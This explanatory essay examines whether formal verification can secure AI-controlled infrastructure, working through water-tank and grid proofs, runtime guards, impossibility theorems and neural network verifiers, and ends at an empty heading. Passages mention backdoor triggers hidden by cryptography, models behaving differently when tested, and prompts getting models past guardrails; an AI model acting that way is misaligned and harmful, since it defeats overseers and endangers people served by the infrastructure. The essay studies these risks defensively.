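# Whether formal verification can secure critical infrastructure controlled by AI systems

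## What a proof says and where AI controls infrastructure

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification in every case that a model of the system allows. Engineers have applied it to processors, compilers, railway signalling and flight software, where one overlooked case can kill people or cost a great deal of money. Critical infrastructure means the services that a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, drinking water and transport (the legal lists differ by country). Operators have begun to give some decisions to AI systems, mostly programs that learn from past data how to forecast, recommend or act. Whether proof can make such systems safe enough to trust depends on what the proof establishes and where in the infrastructure the AI is used.

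### Testing, proof and the form of the claim

A test runs a system on chosen inputs and records what happens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that argues for mathematical guarantees on AI systems in general, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. One can infer that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only on roads like those of the test. If other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around autonomous cars, the inference no longer holds. Testers can also miss a failure, and an attacker may be better at finding it.

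A proof covers all inputs, including those nobody thought to try, but it applies to a description of the system rather than the system itself. Every such result has the form "under assumptions A, plant model M with controller C satisfies specification S."

The plant model is the set of equations or rules that stand for the physical system, with the disturbances they allow. Fink, Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review from the European particle physics laboratory, write plant and controller as three equations. Leaving out their explicit dependence on time, and with g for the measurement, these are:

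- x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)): the next state follows from the present state x and the control action u
- y(t) = g(x(t)): the sensors turn the state into a measurement y
- u(t) = κ(r(t), y(t)): the controller turns a target value r and the measurement into an action

A neural network can serve as the controller κ. It can also serve as the plant model f, in which case the model is learned from data and any proof inherits the model's errors.

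The specification is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. "The temperature must never go above 60°C" is easy to make precise, but "the temperature should stabilise around 30°C" takes more work because someone must decide how close and how soon. Fink and colleagues describe a chain in which a safety engineer writes the requirement, a control engineer makes it concrete and a specialist in formal methods turns it into logic. These people use different vocabularies, and the review reports that they often misunderstand each other. Getting the specification right is important because a proof that the system meets it can be valid even if the specification is wrong.

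### A water tank, worked in full

Take a tank whose level h must stay between 1 and 9 m. Each minute the inflow adds some amount d between 0 and 0.5 m, and an AI system picks a pump rate u that removes between 0 and 1 m. The level a minute later is

h′ = h + d − u.

Assume nothing about how the AI picks u. It may be a large neural network, it may be badly trained, or an intruder may have tampered with it. Between the AI and the pump sits a runtime guard, a small component that checks each action of the AI controller and blocks, corrects or replaces unsafe ones. This guard lets through only values with

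max(0, h − 8.5) ≤ u ≤ min(1, h − 1).

Suppose the level is in range at the start of a minute. The guard keeps u at or above h − 8.5 and the inflow is at most 0.5, so h′ ≤ h + 0.5 − (h − 8.5) = 9. The guard also keeps u at or below h − 1 and the inflow is never negative, so h′ ≥ h + 0 − (h − 1) = 1. The level is therefore still in range a minute later, and the same argument applies to every later minute.

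This would be worthless if the guard sometimes demanded the impossible, so the proof also has to show that an allowed u always exists. That comes down to the lower limit never exceeding the upper one, which takes four comparisons:

- 0 ≤ 1, trivially
- 0 ≤ h − 1, because h is at least 1
- h − 8.5 ≤ 1, because h is at most 9
- h − 8.5 ≤ h − 1, whatever h is

So the tank is safe whatever the AI does. Most of the time the guard has no effect, because between 2 and 8.5 m its limits are 0 and 1, the full range of the pump. At 8.8 m it raises the minimum rate to 0.3, and at 1.4 m it lowers the maximum to 0.4.

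Here S is the range from 1 to 9 m, M is the equation for h′, and C is the AI together with its guard. Under A, the level must start in range, the inflow must stay within its bounds, the sensor must be exact and the pump must run at the commanded rate. Inflow and pumping must also be steady within each minute, since a burst of inflow in the first few seconds could lift the level past 9 m before the pump caught up.

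If the inflow is 1.2 m in a minute when the tank stands at 9 m, the level ends at 9 + 1.2 − 1 = 9.2 m even with the pump at full rate. If the storm goes on, the level rises another 0.2 m each minute. At 9.6 m the guard's lower limit is 1.1, which is more than the pump can do, so no permitted value is left. Replacing 8.5 with 8 would make the guard more cautious, and the same proof would then cover inflows of up to 1 m a minute, the pump's capacity. Larger inflows require a bigger pump or an overflow channel, which a proof cannot replace.

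The sensor can also fail. Suppose it reads 0.6 m low when the true level is 9 m. The guard receives 8.4, calculates a lower limit of max(0, −0.1) = 0 and permits u = 0. With an inflow of 0.5 m, the level reaches 9.5 m, though the pump could have removed more water. A software change can prevent this failure if the sensor error has an assumed bound. The guard then computes its lower limit from the highest true level consistent with the reading and its upper limit from the lowest, ignoring levels outside 1 to 9 m, which the proof already excludes. With a bound of 0.6 m, a reading of 8.4 could mean a true level of 9.0, so the guard requires a pump rate of at least 0.5. But the 0.6 m bound is an assumption that somebody has to justify.

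*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British government research programme on AI and formal verification, argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, what people have to trust is increasingly the specifications and the assumptions around them, so those are what people must audit. In the tank example, the figure of 0.5 m, which presumably came from rainfall records, deserves more suspicion than the algebra.

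Ammann also proposes checking, while the system runs, whether observations fit the mathematical model. This check would catch the storm, because under the model, full pumping should lower the level by at least 0.5 m, and the sensor shows it rising by 0.2 m. But it would catch the storm a minute late, which is too late for a tank already at 9 m. The check would probably miss the faulty sensor. If the error grew slowly, every reading is wrong by about the same amount, so the changes between readings look normal.

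### Four things a proof can be about

People who say that a system "is verified" may mean any of four different things, and the tank example illustrates all four.

A proof about the software might show that the guard's code computes exactly the two limits above and never crashes, and that no other program on the same machine can overwrite its memory. Such a proof doesn't cover how the water behaves, so if the formula in the specification is wrong, the code will still compute that formula.

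A proof can be about the input-output function of a neural network. In Fink and colleagues' formulation, it shows that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For the tank, one might prove that the network outputs a pump rate of at least 0.5 for every reading from 8.5 to 9 m. A neural network verifier, a program that computes proven bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, can settle such claims without a plant model. In earlier work at CERN, engineers checked properties like this for a cooling-tower controller, such as whether the network can output a fan speed within a certain range. Fink and colleagues note that most tools take X to be only a small neighbourhood around one chosen input. The proof also covers only the network's output. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications over inputs and outputs from specifications over inputs and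 outcomes. The practical concern is the outcome, which for the tank means that it does not overflow.

A proof about outcomes has to cover the closed loop, meaning the controller and plant together, each acting on the other over time. The network's action changes the level, the new level is the network's next input, and the claim has to hold along the whole sequence. Fink and colleagues report that methods for single outputs are generally not enough for this. Many tools compute which states the system can reach within a fixed number of steps. For a claim without a time limit, one can look for a certificate, an object that is easier to check than to find and whose validity implies the property. In the tank, the interval from 1 to 9 m is such a certificate, since the proof only had to show that a level inside it stays inside it over one minute. A closed-loop proof can also establish more than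 safety, such as that the level settles near 5 m after a disturbance.

The tank proof above covers the commands an AI may issue, not the AI's internal workings. This is a great advantage when the AI is too large or too obscure to analyse. Ammann describes a fuller version for physical systems, in which a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller have a certificate for their joint behaviour. However, limits on commands guarantee only what the specification contains. An AI constrained by the tank's guard could still hold the level at 1 m all week, leaving the town no reserve, or switch the pump between its permitted extremes every minute until it wore out.

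These proofs depend on one another. The limits on commands offer little protection if the guard's software has a bug. The software therefore belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proven claim to be true of the real system, including the specification, model, proof checker and hardware.

### The layers of control

Infrastructure is controlled in layers, and how much harm a bad command can do and how long anyone has to notice it depend on the layer. The best public account of AI uses by layer is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and operate physical equipment. The guidance sorts it by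 the Purdue model, a standard scheme running from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The table roughly maps those levels to four layers of control.

| Layer | What it does | In a waterworks | AI uses in CISA's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection devices | Cut power or flow when a reading passes a limit | Float switch that stops the inflow | Field devices supply data for training models |
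| Local controllers | Hold equipment at a set-point | Controller that keeps a valve at a given opening | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or maintain a known safe state |
| Control room | Watches the whole process and chooses set-points | Operators who set flows and chemical doses | Early warnings of faults, recommendations to operators |
| Scheduling | Plans hours or days ahead | Pumping at night, when power is cheap | Maintenance forecasts; agents and language models for business workflows |

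A set-point is a target value sent to equipment, such as how much power a generator should produce. The lower layers can usually override the upper ones. For example, a relay opens its circuit breaker on excess current, whatever the control room commands. So infrastructure already has some guards, but they mostly protect equipment. A relay that protects a power line by disconnecting it may cut off a district's electricity.

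### Where AI has control today

AI in critical infrastructure can advise, choose set-points, control equipment directly, or work as a language-model agent, a program that reads text and calls software tools on its own initiative.

In power grids, AI still usually plays an advisory role. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in the control room of TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, that recommends ways of reconnecting parts of the network to relieve overloaded lines. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a study from Delft, classes such tools as assistance because they give context and recommendations, which control-room operators can ignore. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, also presents machine learning as real-time support for operators' decisions.

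Switzerland has gone further. A grid must match generation to consumption at every moment, and its operator corrects the remaining imbalance with control energy, which is reserve power available at short notice. Swissgrid (2026) reports that its Optimizer determines which control energy the grid needs, selects the cheapest offers and activates them, all fully automatically. Human operators check the system regularly. These checks are a safeguard, but they take place after the energy is already flowing, so they differ from approving each command.

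Of the well-documented cases, South Korean drinking water treatment gives AI the most control. According to *AI Water Treatment Plant*, a page by the state water company K-water, sensors at its Hwaseong plant report to supervisory computers, and the AI computes control values and then operates equipment, for instance by turning pumps on and off. Shin (2025) reports in a company presentation, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, that the AI controls all eight treatment processes and recalculates every one to five minutes. It predicts the level of the treated-water tank and sets the opening of the inlet valves, which is the tank problem above with the AI controlling the inflow. For chemicals, it sorts raw water into ten types and uses different models for conditions such as heavy rain or excess algae. Most of the model types Shin lists are collections of decision trees, so "AI control" here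 need not mean a neural network. The company says the scheme includes 43 plants.

Neither K-water's page nor Shin's slides set out a procedure for overruling the AI. A1-HRD (2025), a network of Asian waterworks whose members visited Hwaseong in October 2024, reports that people have minimal involvement in the chemical doses the AI calculates. It also reports that the plant has 25 employees, who work in two shifts in teams of four, so staff are there and can presumably take over. Yet Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, says the plant benefits from adjusting to sudden changes, such as cloudy water after heavy rain, without manual intervention. During such changes, the water is most likely to fall outside the range of the one to three years of operating data behind the models, and an assumption about inflow or water quality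 is most likely to fail.

By contrast, CISA's guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to make sure that any process under AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes another kind of automatic check, tried by a Korean research institute. The institute's system predicts the dose of coagulant, the chemical that clumps dirt together, at one-hour intervals and tests each prediction in a simulated plant before using it in the real one. This is sensible engineering, but it is still a test, and unless the simulation bounds the errors in its forecast, it covers only the one future it simulates.

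No language-model agent is publicly known to have reached this level of control. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that in July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced an award for a research project called "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine". CISA's guidance places language models mainly in business networks and says that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. An agent is also the hardest of the four roles to state a theorem about, because its input is open-ended text and no one can write down the set X of inputs it should handle correctly. The commands it can send are easier to specify, because a pump rate, for example, is a number between 0 and 1 whether a small regression model or a language model chooses it.

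## What theory allows and rules out

Some of the best-known theorems in computer science rule out any general method for deciding whether programs are safe, and several papers from 2026 extend such theorems to AI. These theorems concern methods that have to work for every system in some very large class, so they don't rule out a proof for one particular system, such as the few lines of algebra for the water tank. For infrastructure, it matters whether a given controller, guard or plant model falls into one of these classes, and what an engineer loses by accepting a method that sometimes gives no answer.

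### Programs, plants and networks

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can read an arbitrary program and always determine, correctly and in finite time, whether it has the property. The theorem applies to programs in a language that can express every computation, with no limit on how long they run. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a command to open a valve.

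*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of a program that opens a safe, which can be adapted to a waterworks. Suppose an AI agent there writes a script that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the drain valve if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The script is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have been unable to settle the conjecture since 1742, but they know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the script would pass any test of practical length. Any other computation could replace the search, with the valve set to open if that computation ever stops. A method that judged all such scripts correctly would therefore determine which computations stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

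Plants raise a similar problem even when the software is simple. A tank with a valve combines switching with continuous motion. The standard model for such a system is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes and continuous quantities that follow a different law in each mode. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998; conference version 1995) gives the example of a tank whose level falls at any rate between 2 and 4 cm per second in one valve position and rises at any rate between 1 and 3 cm per second in the other. The paper examines whether such a system can get from its starting states into a given set of states, such as those in which the tank overflows.

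For models with rates bounded in this way, an algorithm can always find the answer if the model meets two conditions. The model must never compare two quantities that move under different laws, and it must give a quantity a fresh value whenever the law for that quantity changes. Without either condition, no algorithm can answer the question for every such model. This is true even for models with only clocks and one stopwatch, because they can imitate a simple machine with two counters, and such machines can carry out any computation.

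Real tanks violate the condition about fresh values, since the water doesn't jump to a new level when the valve turns. So a tank whose pump runs on timers belongs to a class for which no general decision procedure exists. Mitra concludes in *Reachability analysis*, a set of lecture slides, that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for this class of models, which is true if the procedure must always finish. Henzinger and colleagues also describe a procedure that may run forever. It computes the states that the system can reach in one step, then in two, and so on, until it finds a forbidden state or no new states. If it stops, its answer is correct, and the verification tool HyTech, which implements it, has handled examples of practical interest. The tank proof didn't need this search, because the interval from 1 to 9 m is a certificate and checking it takes one step.

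The obstacle to verifying a neural network of fixed size is time. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs (plus a constant) if that is positive and zero otherwise. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues argued that, for such networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region leads to an output in a forbidden region, where linear inequalities describe both regions. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) fills a gap in their argument. NP-complete means, roughly, that a violation is quick to confirm given the right hint, but no known algorithm finds violations quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

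Here the hint is a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Given that list, the network behaves like a linear function, so linear programming, a standard technique, can solve the rest of the problem quickly. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ such lists, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the contrasting case in which every neuron simply passes on its weighted sum and the whole problem is one linear program. This suggests why verifiers do better on small input regions, where many neurons stay either on or off throughout and the verifier has to try both options only for the others.

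### What a sound approximation gives up

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. An engineer building a guard can choose which program to use, so she can write one she can prove safe and reject any alternative she can't find a proof for, even if some of them are safe.

Most verification tools replace the set of things the system can do with a larger set that is easier to calculate, called an over-approximation. If the larger set contains nothing forbidden, neither does the real one, so the method is "sound", meaning that a verdict of "safe" is reliable. If the larger set does contain something forbidden, the system may still be safe, but the tool cannot determine whether it is. Over-approximation therefore gives up completeness, the ability to confirm every true claim.

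A small network for the tank makes this easy to see. Suppose that for high water levels it sets the pump rate to u = 0.6 + a − b, with two ReLU neurons:

- a = max(0, h − 8.5)
- b = max(0, h − 8.75)

The claim is that u is at least 0.5 for every level from 8.5 to 9 m. A simple verifier bounds each neuron separately. Over this range a lies between 0 and 0.5 and b between 0 and 0.25, so the verifier can guarantee only a rate of at least 0.6 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.35. The claim is true, but the verifier cannot prove it because this bound combines a = 0 with b = 0.25, which no single water level produces. Splitting the range at 8.75 m lets the verifier prove the claim. Below the split b is 0, and above it a is at least 0.25 and b at most 0.25, so u is at least 0.6 in both parts.

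Each split takes computing time, and in bad cases the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of neurons, as expected for an NP-complete problem. An over-cautious plant model instead restricts what the AI can do. If the tank's guard is designed for an inflow of 1 m a minute rather than 0.5 m, the AI can use the pump's full range only when the level is between 2 and 8 m, rather than between 2 and 8.5 m. The operator then has half a metre less freely usable storage, even on days without rain.

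### The impossibility results of 2026

Pérez-Acle's theorem is the most carefully delimited of the new results. An AI agent writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The theorem has these premises:

- The programming language can express every computation, and nothing bounds the running time.
- The rule concerns what the program visibly does, rather than its text.
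- Every verdict needs a certificate, which a machine can check in finite time.

If a requirement has the form "never do this", the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens. But no set of checkable rules covers all the compliant programs and none of the others. For two other requirements, that the output never depends on a secret and that every request eventually gets an answer, no such set of rules exists for either the compliant programs or the violating ones.

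For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so no certificate can exist, and the program never does the forbidden thing. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking program.

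A limit on running time makes every question about a program's behavior decidable, but finding the answer may still take a long time. For some programs, a checker that is right about every program must run for about as long as it would take to run them up to the limit. The finite memory of real computers hardly helps, because a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states. Stepping through every state of a machine with only 64 bits, at a billion states per second, would take about 585 years.

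These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle measured how often they come up in 2.2 million random programs. Of these programs, 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, while tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. Hard cases are therefore rare among random programs. This gives some reassurance about accidents but very little about attackers, who can write a hard case deliberately.

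The theorem does not cover the tank's guard, because the guard checks a pump rate rather than a program. Pérez-Acle likewise lists runtime monitors among the mechanisms the theorem does not cover, because they stop the forbidden operation when it occurs and do not try to predict it.

The theorem does apply to an agent that writes new control code and uploads it to the plant's equipment. But the gatekeeper needs only a checkable set of programs that includes every program it must admit and no unsafe ones, even if the set leaves out some safe programs. For a waterworks, that set might be pump schedules written as tables of times and rates. Checking that every rate lies between 0 and 1 is trivial, and a runtime guard can still handle the water level. The operator gives up the safe programs outside the set, but a waterworks presumably doesn't need most of them.

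*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that any fixed verifier, because it is finite, cannot certify every compliant case above a certain complexity. The paper therefore argues for attaching a separate certificate to each case. The main result of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is that no verifier of AI with general abilities can be infallible, complete and fast at once. The paper adds that people can certify such a system at one fixed instant, but that no algorithm can extend the check through changes the system makes to itself.

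If the waterworks operator retrains the AI every spring, a proof about the old network's outputs no longer applies to the new one. A proof about the guard stays valid unless the AI can rewrite the guard, which engineers can prevent by running the two on separate hardware.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew the broadest conclusion. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, which it said implies that some prompt will always get an AI system to disregard its rules. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which a peer-reviewed security journal published in May 2026, considers a system that accepts text prompts, a policy that forbids some of them, and a checker that accepts a true statement when it has a valid proof. The paper proves that no such checker can confirm every true statement about the forbidden prompts.

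The statement in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt. For any n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many algorithms of length n or less. If the checker could confirm the statement for at least one prompt, an algorithm could search through all prompts and proofs, find a confirmed case and output that prompt. This algorithm needs only about log₂ n bits plus a constant, which is less than n when n is large, so its existence would contradict the confirmed statement.

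The reasoning is a valid version of a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But the statement it shows to be unprovable is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. The theorem also holds for the checker of a filter that blocks every prompt, even though no attack can get past that filter. So the theorem doesn't establish Vassilev and NIST's conclusion that some prompt will get past any set of guardrails.

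The conclusion may still be true of chatbots. Vassilev cites a public competition in which attacks on language-model agents almost always succeeded, and this seems better evidence than the theorem. But his list of guardrails also includes safety interlocks, and the tank's guard is a counterexample for those, because its proof holds whatever prompts the AI receives.

NIST recommends continuing to look for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the proof. Formal verification can help most with limiting the damage. If a control room uses a language-model agent, its designers can assume that someone will eventually get the agent to send any command it can send, and prove that the guard keeps the plant safe anyway.

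### The case for guaranteed safe AI

The theorems do not rule out proofs about particular systems, but a proof about outcomes also needs a plant model, and many people doubt that anyone can supply a good enough one. Dalrymple and colleagues think this can be done often enough to support a research programme. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI and define it by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is in effect a plant model that covers everything relevant that the AI might affect and, where feasible, includes too much rather than too little. The safety specification should encode how much risk society accepts, and the verifier produces the guarantee.

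Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" to mean either a proof that the system always meets the specification or a reliable upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Where neither is available, they also accept an estimate of such a bound, provided that the estimate converges with more computation. An operator who is told that a system is "guaranteed safe" should therefore ask which of the three is meant.

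Much of the argument for formal verification concerns the limits of testing. Someone could train a hidden trigger into a model and use cryptography to make it very hard for testers to detect. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. A capable system might also recognise the test environment and behave differently there. The trigger is probably the most relevant example for infrastructure, because a utility that buys a trained controller usually can't inspect how the supplier trained it.

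They also draw on the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers don't have an exact model of wind and traffic, so they calculate with loads larger than they expect and add a margin. The example therefore perhaps supports cautious modelling more than proof.

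Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's co-authors, had made stronger claims in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). They argue that AI will soon make the necessary proofs feasible, and they extend the idea to physical devices. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, AI hardware that provably works only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them.

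The word "only" is hard to defend for infrastructure in general, since aircraft and nuclear power stations reached high levels of safety through certification that relies largely on analysis, testing and redundancy. But Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind AI that is more capable than the people testing it, and the record of aircraft is weak evidence either way about such AI. Their sensor is a useful test of the idea. At an unstaffed substation, a proof can establish that the software erases the key whenever the tamper switch opens. Somebody has to establish by experiment that nobody can drill through the casing without opening the switch, because that depends on the metal and on the attacker's tools and patience.

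### Does a proof need a complete model?

Sceptics object to this whole programme because proofs are about symbols, and no set of symbols fully describes a physical system. Even with perfect equations, engineers would have to measure the system's current state, and for many of the dangers people worry about most, neither the equations nor the measurements exist. For example, predicting whether a new genetic sequence could hurt anyone might require a model of the human body. More capable AI would not solve this problem quickly, because even a better prover needs data that only instruments and experiments can provide.

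How much of this applies to infrastructure is easiest to judge on a case. Take a rural power line with houses and solar panels at its far end. An AI system chooses the voltage s at the substation, as a percentage of the nominal value, and the voltage V at the far end must stay between 95 and 105. A much simplified model is

V = s − kP.

P is the power flowing to the far end in megawatts, negative when the panels produce more than the houses use, and k is the voltage drop per megawatt. The proof needs only bounds on P and k, for example P between −1 and 3 and k between 0 and 2.2, whereas a complete model would have to predict all electricity use and cloud cover. With these bounds, the far-end voltage is between s − 6.6 and s + 2.2, so it stays within its limits whenever s is between 101.6 and 102.8. A guard can keep s in that range whatever the AI requests.

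This model is nondeterministic, meaning it allows every behaviour within the bounds and does not predict which one will happen. Henzinger and colleagues model the flow rates in their tank the same way, and point out that such bounds can conservatively approximate any set of movements. The measurement objection is also much weaker, because P only has to lie in the range and nobody has to know its exact value.

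The bounds limit what anyone can prove. Suppose more households install solar panels and exports can reach 2 MW. The far-end voltage could then rise to s + 4.4, so s must not exceed 100.6, but the evening peak still requires at least 101.6. No fixed setting satisfies both limits, so no verifier can prove one safe. A guard that reads the present flow can still find a permitted setting if the flow changes by at most 1 MW before the next decision and the transformer can follow in time, because it never has to allow for the evening peak and the midday exports at once. This replaces an assumption about the whole day with assumptions about a meter, a transformer and the next few minutes. These are easier to check, and a monitor can raise an alarm when exports exceed the assumed maximum.

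The sceptics have a stronger case about effects the equation leaves out. V = s − kP has no term for the first moments after a short circuit, or for solar inverters whose control software sets off an oscillation between them. Widening the range of P doesn't help, because these effects are not values of P. Cautious bounds therefore work well for uncertainty about quantities in the model but poorly for mechanisms it omits. As with the storm at the tank, monitoring may detect such a mechanism too late for anyone to act.

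Probabilities have a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two level sensors that each fail once in a thousand days would then fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if both sit in a pit that floods, they fail together, and the calculated probability is far too low. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the failures are independent, which depends on where the sensors were installed.

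The remaining reply to the sceptics is to prove narrower properties. Proving that a DNA synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list requires no model of the human body, although the machine will still produce a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list. Limits on voltage and water level are similarly narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss a much wider specification, that an AI never takes an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed, and they acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. Cutting power during a heatwave can kill people, but so can leaving power on in a line that then starts a fire. No one has yet written a specification that handles such choices in general.

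The modelling objection is therefore strong against a guarantee of no harm, but much weaker against a guarantee about the voltage on a single line. The table sorts properties of an AI-controlled plant by how much a proof of each must assume about the world.

| Property | Example | What a proof would rest on |
|---|---|---|
| **Provable of the artefact itself** | | |
| Command limits | The guard never passes on a pump rate outside the limits it has computed | Correct specification, compiler and processor, and no route around the guard |
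| No memory errors | No other program can overwrite the guard's limits | The same, including the hardware that separates programs |
| Bounds on a network's output | The rate is at least 0.5 for every reading from 8.5 to 9 m | The exact weights and arithmetic of the network; possibly very long computing time |
| **Provable only relative to a plant model** | | |
| Staying within physical limits | Water between 1 and 9 m, voltage between 95% and 105% | Bounds on inflow, load, sensor error and the response of equipment |
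| Stability | The level settles near 5 m after a disturbance | Equations of motion, including delays |
| A bound on the probability of failure | Both level sensors fail on the same day at most once in a million days | Measured failure rates and a reason to believe in independence |
| **Not yet statable precisely enough to prove** | | |
| No harm to the public | The AI never makes a decision that leads to avoidable deaths | A formal definition of harm and of causation; engineers use narrower limits as substitutes |
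| Sound response to the unforeseen | The AI acts sensibly in an emergency that nobody has imagined | A description of cases that nobody can list; a partial substitute is a switch to a known safe state when an assumption fails |

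## Tests on networks that choose grid set-points

Power grids are a good place to test proofs about a neural network's outputs. Grid operators solve a precisely stated problem, called optimal power flow, many times a day, and a neural network can learn to imitate the solutions. The problem is to find the cheapest generator outputs that respect the grid's limits. Each generator has a range of possible outputs, the voltage at each bus (a point where lines, generators or customers connect) must stay within a band, and a line overheats if it carries too much current.

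### The largest violation

In a simple example, a town's demand D varies between 60 and 180 MW. A distant power station sells electricity at €20 per MWh, but the line from it can carry only 100 MW. A local station charges €50 per MWh. Ignoring losses, the cheapest solution is to run the local station at max(0, D − 100) MW and bring in the rest over the line.

The problem is much slower to solve for real grids because they have hundreds of buses and because, with alternating current (AC), power depends on products of voltages and currents. An operator who wants to try thousands of forecasts needs a faster method, so researchers run a conventional solver on many patterns of demand and train a neural network to reproduce its solutions.

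The trained network will be slightly wrong. Suppose it runs the local station at max(0, 0.9D − 88). When demand is 120 MW, the local station produces 20 MW and the line carries exactly 100 MW. At any lower demand the line is safe, so tests limited to days with demand up to 120 MW would find nothing wrong. But at 180 MW the local station produces 74 MW and the line carries 106 MW.

The worst-case violation for this line is therefore 6 MW. In general, if X is the set of permitted demand patterns, it is

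max over x in X of max(0, flow(x) − limit).

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that the violation never exceeds some number. The best possible guarantee here is 6 MW, but "never more than 50 MW" is also valid. Most published figures for large grids are looser bounds, like the 50 MW one, and nobody knows how far they are above the true worst case.

### How a verifier bounds a neuron

In the example, one can find the worst case by drawing a graph. With hundreds of loads that vary separately, a program has to search for it, and the difficulty lies in the ReLU neurons y = max(0, z). Suppose the program already knows that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. It can then describe the neuron exactly by adding a switch s, which is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

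- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·s
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

If s = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y must equal z. If s = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. A positive z rules out s = 0 and a negative z rules out s = 1, so the inequalities permit only the correct output. With this mixed-integer encoding, a standard optimisation program can maximise the violation and return both the exact worst case and the demand pattern that causes it. The drawback is that the problem is NP-complete and the search can take exponential time.

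The linear relaxation avoids this by letting s take any value from 0 to 1. Raising s loosens the third inequality and tightens the fourth, so y can be largest where the two meet, at s = (z − l)/(u − l). This gives

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For z between −1 and 3, the upper bound on y is 0.75(z + 1), a straight line from 0 at z = −1 to 3 at z = 3. At z = 0 the bound is 0.75, although the true value of y is 0.

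This slack grows from layer to layer. Suppose we subtract a second neuron, max(0, z − 1), from the first. The true difference rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side, so it always lies between 0 and 1. With both neurons relaxed, the verifier can establish only that it lies between −0.5 and 1.5. If a neuron in the next layer receives this difference minus 0.5, its true input range is −0.5 to 0.5, but the verifier has to use −1 to 1, and the relaxed bound at an input of 0 rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Each layer's loose ranges become the next layer's l and u, and after several layers the final bound may be too wide to be useful.

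Even so, linear bounds are much better than treating each neuron separately, because they reflect how neurons depend on the same input. In the small tank network of the previous section, the pump rate was 0.6 + a − b, and separate bounds guaranteed only 0.35. For levels h from 8.5 to 9 m, a is exactly h − 8.5, and the relaxation gives b ≤ 0.5(h − 8.5). The rate is therefore at least 0.6 + 0.5(h − 8.5), which is never below 0.6, the true minimum.

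The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this for whole networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier replaces every operation with linear bounds and combines them into one linear function of the inputs that lies below the quantity of interest. This function's minimum is easy to calculate because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient is at its highest. If the minimum is too low to prove the property, the program splits the region and repeats the calculation, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

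### The Danish studies

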